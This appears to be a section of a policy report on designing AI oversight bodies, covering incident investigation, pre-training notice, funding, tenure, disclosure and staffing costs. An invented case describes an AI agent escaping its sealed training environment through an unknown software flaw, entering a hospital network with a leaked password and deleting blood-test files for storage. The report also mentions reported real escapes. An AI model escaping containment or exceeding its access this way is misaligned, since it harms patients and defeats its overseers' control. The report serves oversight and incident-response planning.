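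Evidence of an AI incident can disappear sooner than the wreckage of a plane, because a model in training keeps changing and a company may routinely delete its logs. AI investigators would therefore need the power to make a company save a copy of everything immediately. They would also need to work faster. Air accident investigations often take more than a year, and by then an AI company might have replaced the model twice. The board usually publishes a preliminary report on a plane crash within about 30 days, which would be a better deadline for AI.

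One regulator could perform the other six functions. The main argument for combining them comes from the June order against Anthropic's models, when the officials who could stop a model had no duty to listen to its testers. Companies may be more guarded with testers who can punish them, but that matters less if the testers have a legal right to access.

A government could instead keep many small bodies and add a coordinator. Stix warned that it is harder for a coordinator to be useful as its work spreads, and that a large membership can slow its reactions. A slow coordinator might be tolerable for agreeing on standards, but it would be a poor choice for an emergency.

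### Permission before a risky stage

Drug regulators are the usual model for approval before sale. The US Food and Drug Administration aims to decide on most new drugs within ten months of accepting an application, or six months for priority drugs, which is too slow for AI models.

A less famous drug rule would suit AI better. Before a company first tries an experimental drug on people, it must send the agency its plans and wait 30 days. If the agency doesn't object, the trial can begin. An AI developer could likewise send in its safety plan 30 days before starting a large training run or giving its agents a new kind of access. The company could write the plan while preparing the run, so the wait might delay it very little.

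The US government has already chosen the same period for a different stage. Its June 2026 executive order asks developers to volunteer access to a new model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*. Earlier drafts reportedly set the period at 90 days. But by the time a model is ready for that release, the company has already trained it and may have been using it for months. The SAFE AI Act comes closer to what is needed because, as Hashim and colleagues describe it, government evaluators would test models before the company used them internally.

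Even this version of the drug model has limits. A drug does nothing until someone takes it, but an AI agent can do damage during the trial. The regulator also can't tell from a training plan everything the finished model will be able to do, so it would have to check again during training.

### Regulators that also promote the industry

Until 1975 the US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Critics complained that it put promotion ahead of regulation, and Congress split the commission in two. The regulatory half became the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

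Not every regulator is that strict about separation. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, Britain's medicines regulator is supposed to enable beneficial research as well as keep drugs safe, and the aviation regulator has to make sure passengers get choice and value for money. These aims can conflict with safety, but few people think British medicines or airliners are dangerous as a result.

The problem is worse when the same official decides whether to hold back a product and gets the credit if the industry grows. The EU AI Office, which also has to promote innovation, comes close to this. The European Commission lists "AI Safety" and "Excellence in AI and Robotics" among the office's units. The Commission could fix this without breaking up the office by giving the head of enforcement the final say on enforcement decisions, with appeals going to the courts.

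Separating regulation from promotion would do less for AI than it did for nuclear power. The British and American governments as a whole want growth from AI, so a regulator would face pressure to support that growth whichever department it belonged to.

### Fees or taxes

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had a budget of about $940 million in 2024, and fees from the companies it regulates covered more than four-fifths of it. The annual fee for each power reactor is more than $5 million. These fees spare taxpayers most of the cost and give the commission an income that grows with its work.

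The United States has 94 commercial reactors, so the commission would lose very little fee income if one closed. An AI regulator that charged only five companies would depend far more on each of them, and so would private auditors. A legislature could reduce this danger by setting the levy in law as a share of revenue and having the treasury cover any shortfall. The legislature should fund the investigation board from taxes, because the board may have to report that the regulator was too lenient with the companies that fund it.

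### Protected terms and better pay

Central banks show how to protect officials who make unpopular decisions. A governor of the US Federal Reserve can serve 14 years, and the law allows dismissal only "for cause". The head of the European Central Bank serves a single eight-year term and so has no reason to please anyone in the hope of reappointment. The US centre, by contrast, had three heads between April and July 2026.

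A fourteen-year term would be too long for someone regulating AI. An official appointed in 2012 would have started before the methods behind today's models existed. Five or six years would be more sensible. It is also harder to judge an AI regulator's performance than a central bank's, because anyone can look up whether a central bank is meeting its inflation target.

In the United States, fixed terms do not reliably protect officials from dismissal. In 2025 President Trump dismissed a member of the National Transportation Safety Board and a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission before their terms ended. A board of several members with a legal duty to publish would still be better than a single director, because the president could not dismiss them all without the public noticing.

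A body also needs to last long enough to attract staff. The June draft of the Great American AI Act would have ended its audit and transparency duties after three years unless Congress renewed them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). An expiry date makes much more sense for a technical rule that may soon be out of date than for an office's core work.

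Pay is the other obstacle, and governments have mostly tried to get around it. In its June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the White House told the federal personnel office to expand a scheme for hiring cybersecurity specialists. A Senate bill would widen the government's authority to hire AI experts and require audits of temporary fellows, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*. Audits are a good idea because fellows could easily take jobs at companies they had tested.

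Pay isn't the only thing that attracts staff. The UK institute began with unusual freedom from civil service procedures, and Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* found that at least two people had moved to the institute from the EU AI Office in 2025. But higher pay would cost little compared with the harm at stake. Giving each of 180 testers an extra $150,000 would cost $27 million a year. In return, the government could ask testers to wait a year after leaving before working for a company they had tested.

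### Public or secret findings

Some findings have to stay secret for a while so they don't help criminals, but officials can also use secrecy to hide a weak test or an awkward result.

The United States leans heavily towards secrecy. The June order set up a classified process for measuring how good models are at hacking, and it gives no criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" who get early access. As of mid-October, the administration hadn't published its framework for reviewing models. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders didn't know which models the framework covered or whether it stopped companies from sharing those models with foreign governments. Companies may not have seen the framework either, in which case they can't be sure they are complying with it.

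The companies' own arrangements are no more open. The companies that signed the White House accord want its independent oversight committee to meet by 31 January 2027, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), but the accord doesn't require anyone to publish what the committee hears.

An AI regulator could adopt a practice from computer security, where researchers who find a flaw often give the company 90 days to fix it before publishing their findings. The regulator could announce straight away that it had tested a model and whether the model had passed, then publish the details after 90 days. It could withhold some things permanently, such as instructions for making a pathogen, as long as a few members of the legislature with security clearance could read the full report.

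### An agent in a hospital network

The following invented case applies the specification. A company in California is training a model, partly by having agents write and run code on sealed computers. It is 6 p.m. on Friday in California and 2 a.m. on Saturday in Leeds, England.

An AI agent running on a developer's systems could find an unknown flaw in another company's software and use it to reach the internet. Stan reported that OpenAI's models got out in much the same way in July. Only the developer can see this happen, so in an adequate system its monitoring would stop the job automatically and wake an engineer if it happened at 2 a.m. The regulator wouldn't need to watch every training run. It could check the monitoring by having a harmless test agent try to get out, without warning the developer's security staff.

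By 3 a.m. the agent has used a leaked password to get into a Leeds hospital's network, because it needs storage for its task. It deletes files to make room, including some from the system that handles blood tests. Nurses notice that results have stopped arriving, and the hospital switches to paper.

At 4 a.m. the hospital calls the National Cyber Security Centre. Everyone assumes the attackers are criminals seeking a ransom. Reporting works reasonably well today, although British rules give a hospital up to 72 hours, while EU rules require an early warning within 24.

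By 6 a.m. analysts have traced the attack to a rented server in Frankfurt, but they can't trace it any further. A cybercrime treaty gives them a contact in Germany at any hour, but the German police don't know whose agent it is either. The Stop Rogue AI Act, which two members of Congress announced in September, would address part of this problem. WLRN reports that it would have the US standards agency write guidelines on tracking agents and verifying who built them. Until guidelines like these exist, the analysts have to wait for the company to come forward.

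When it is 7 a.m. in Leeds, an engineer in California reads an alert from five hours earlier. She can see that an agent has reached a hospital, but not what it has done there. California law may not require a report, because as far as she knows nobody is hurt. A federal law could easily have the same gap, because according to LawAI, the reporting duties in the June draft were similar to those in California and New York.

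An adequate law would require the company to call an emergency desk within an hour of discovering that a model had got into somebody else's computers, even if it had done no harm. The desk would already have the British report and could connect it to the company's within minutes. Today that might take days. Hugging Face, for example, waited five days to learn whose agent had broken in.

At 8 a.m. somebody has to decide whether to stop the model. Most companies would stop it themselves, but this one might hesitate, because a pause is expensive and its managers aren't sure that the agent is to blame. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary step in if there were an "imminent catastrophic risk", but harm to a single hospital might not qualify. Under Anthropic's draft bill, as Baker Botts describes it, the department would first have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, where it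 would be 3 a.m. on Saturday.

A duty officer should be able to order a 72-hour halt that lapses unless a court extends it. If a training run costs $5 million a day, a mistaken halt would waste up to $15 million, which the government could repay. Waiting until Monday could be much worse for the patients. But halting the model may not be enough. If the agent has left software running in Frankfurt, German officials will have to get the server's owner to shut it down.

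By 10 a.m. ambulances are taking patients elsewhere, and the hospital is telling the public about the disruption. Other hospitals urgently need to know that an AI agent was responsible and how it got in. The nuclear industry uses a seven-level scale to communicate quickly how serious an event is. *A policy professional's perspective on preventing TAI risks*, a set of notes from 2019 on what AI policy could learn from British nuclear safety, proposed a similar system for sharing information about AI. By the time the notes were published in 2022, their author no longer saw much need for it. After the incidents of 2026, the original proposal looks more sensible than those later doubts.

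The investigation begins on Sunday, and the investigators need the company's logs and a copy of the model as it was on Friday evening. In aviation, the country where a plane crashed normally leads the investigation, and the countries that designed and built the plane have the right to take part. Under the same rule, Britain would lead and an American board would secure the evidence in California. The first public report would come out within 30 days.

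The table shows which of these steps a public body is responsible for today, assuming the company or hospital was in the place named at the top.

| Step | UK | US | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the escape | No | No | No |
| Take the hospital's report | Yes (National Cyber Security Centre) | Yes (federal cybersecurity agency) | Yes (national cybersecurity authorities) |
| Take the company's report | No | Partly (California's emergency office) | Partly (EU AI Office) |
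| Connect the two reports | Partly (agentic unit) | No | No |
| Order a halt | No | Partly (Commerce Department) | Partly (EU AI Office) |
| Find the cause | Partly (agentic unit) | Partly (FBI, state attorneys general) | Partly (EU AI Office) |
| Tell the public | Partly (health service) | Partly (health authorities) | Partly (health authorities) |

Three of the 21 cells have a clear owner, and all three concern the hospital's report, which governments would have wanted for any cyberattack. Seven have no owner. The EU AI Office is marked "partly" because lawyers disagree about whether its powers reach a model that is still in training. Britain's agentic unit is too, because it is new and has no legal right to a company's logs. The FBI and state attorneys general can demand evidence, but their job is to find out whether someone broke the law, and perhaps nobody did in this case.

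### What it would cost

The best-known American request is $100 million a year for the US centre for fiscal 2027 to 2029. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reported that figure from the June draft. The rest of the estimate uses $350,000 per employee, roughly what the transportation safety board spends.

| Part | Staff | Cost per year |
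|---|---|---|
| Testing | 180 | $100m, including $37m for computing |
| Rules and enforcement | 150 | $52.5m |
| Investigation board | 40 | $14m |
| Emergency desk | 30 | $10.5m |
| Foresight and publications | 20 | $7m |
| Total | 420 | $184m |

The staff for rules and enforcement would include ten evaluators at each of five companies, along with about 100 lawyers, inspectors and technical writers. The emergency desk would have six seats. Each seat needs five people to cover it around the clock, because a week has 168 hours and one person covers about 34 of them after holidays and training.

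The total is about a fifth of what the nuclear regulator spends. If five companies split the cost equally, each would pay about $37 million a year. That is less than 1% of $5 billion, the revenue level at which the FRONTIER Act would require a licensed auditor.

Computing is the least certain cost. Agents now work on tasks that take many hours, and testing them thoroughly means running each task many times. If computing cost three times as much, the total would rise to about $258 million. Private auditors could do some of the testing, though the regulator would still have to check their work. California passed laws in October that create a process for validating such auditors, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

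Britain is closer to having the money for these bodies than the legal powers. A 20-person investigation board might add about £4 million a year to what the country already plans to spend on the UK institute and the agentic unit. But nobody in Britain has the legal power to demand a model or a log, or to order a halt.

The EU has the opposite problem. Most people in its safety unit have technical backgrounds, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work on AI safety*, but the unit is small. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* counts 71 people in the two units that enforce the AI rules, with about 40 more posts due during 2027. In early 2025 Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, asked for more than 200 people to implement the rules. The figure of 160 that also circulates covers the whole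 AI Office, including people who don't work on safety, according to Transformer's report on the hiring struggles.

If the Commission fills all the new posts, the two units will have about 111 people, roughly 90 fewer than Voss wanted. At €200,000 each, those additional 90 people would cost about €18 million a year.

Congress probably won't create all the American bodies at once. 80,000 Hours expects that another shocking incident could make politicians far more willing to act, and wants people to draft good laws before it happens. But the emergency desk could open before then and start by taking voluntary calls from companies. It would cost about $10.5 million a year, roughly what the US centre received in fiscal 2026.
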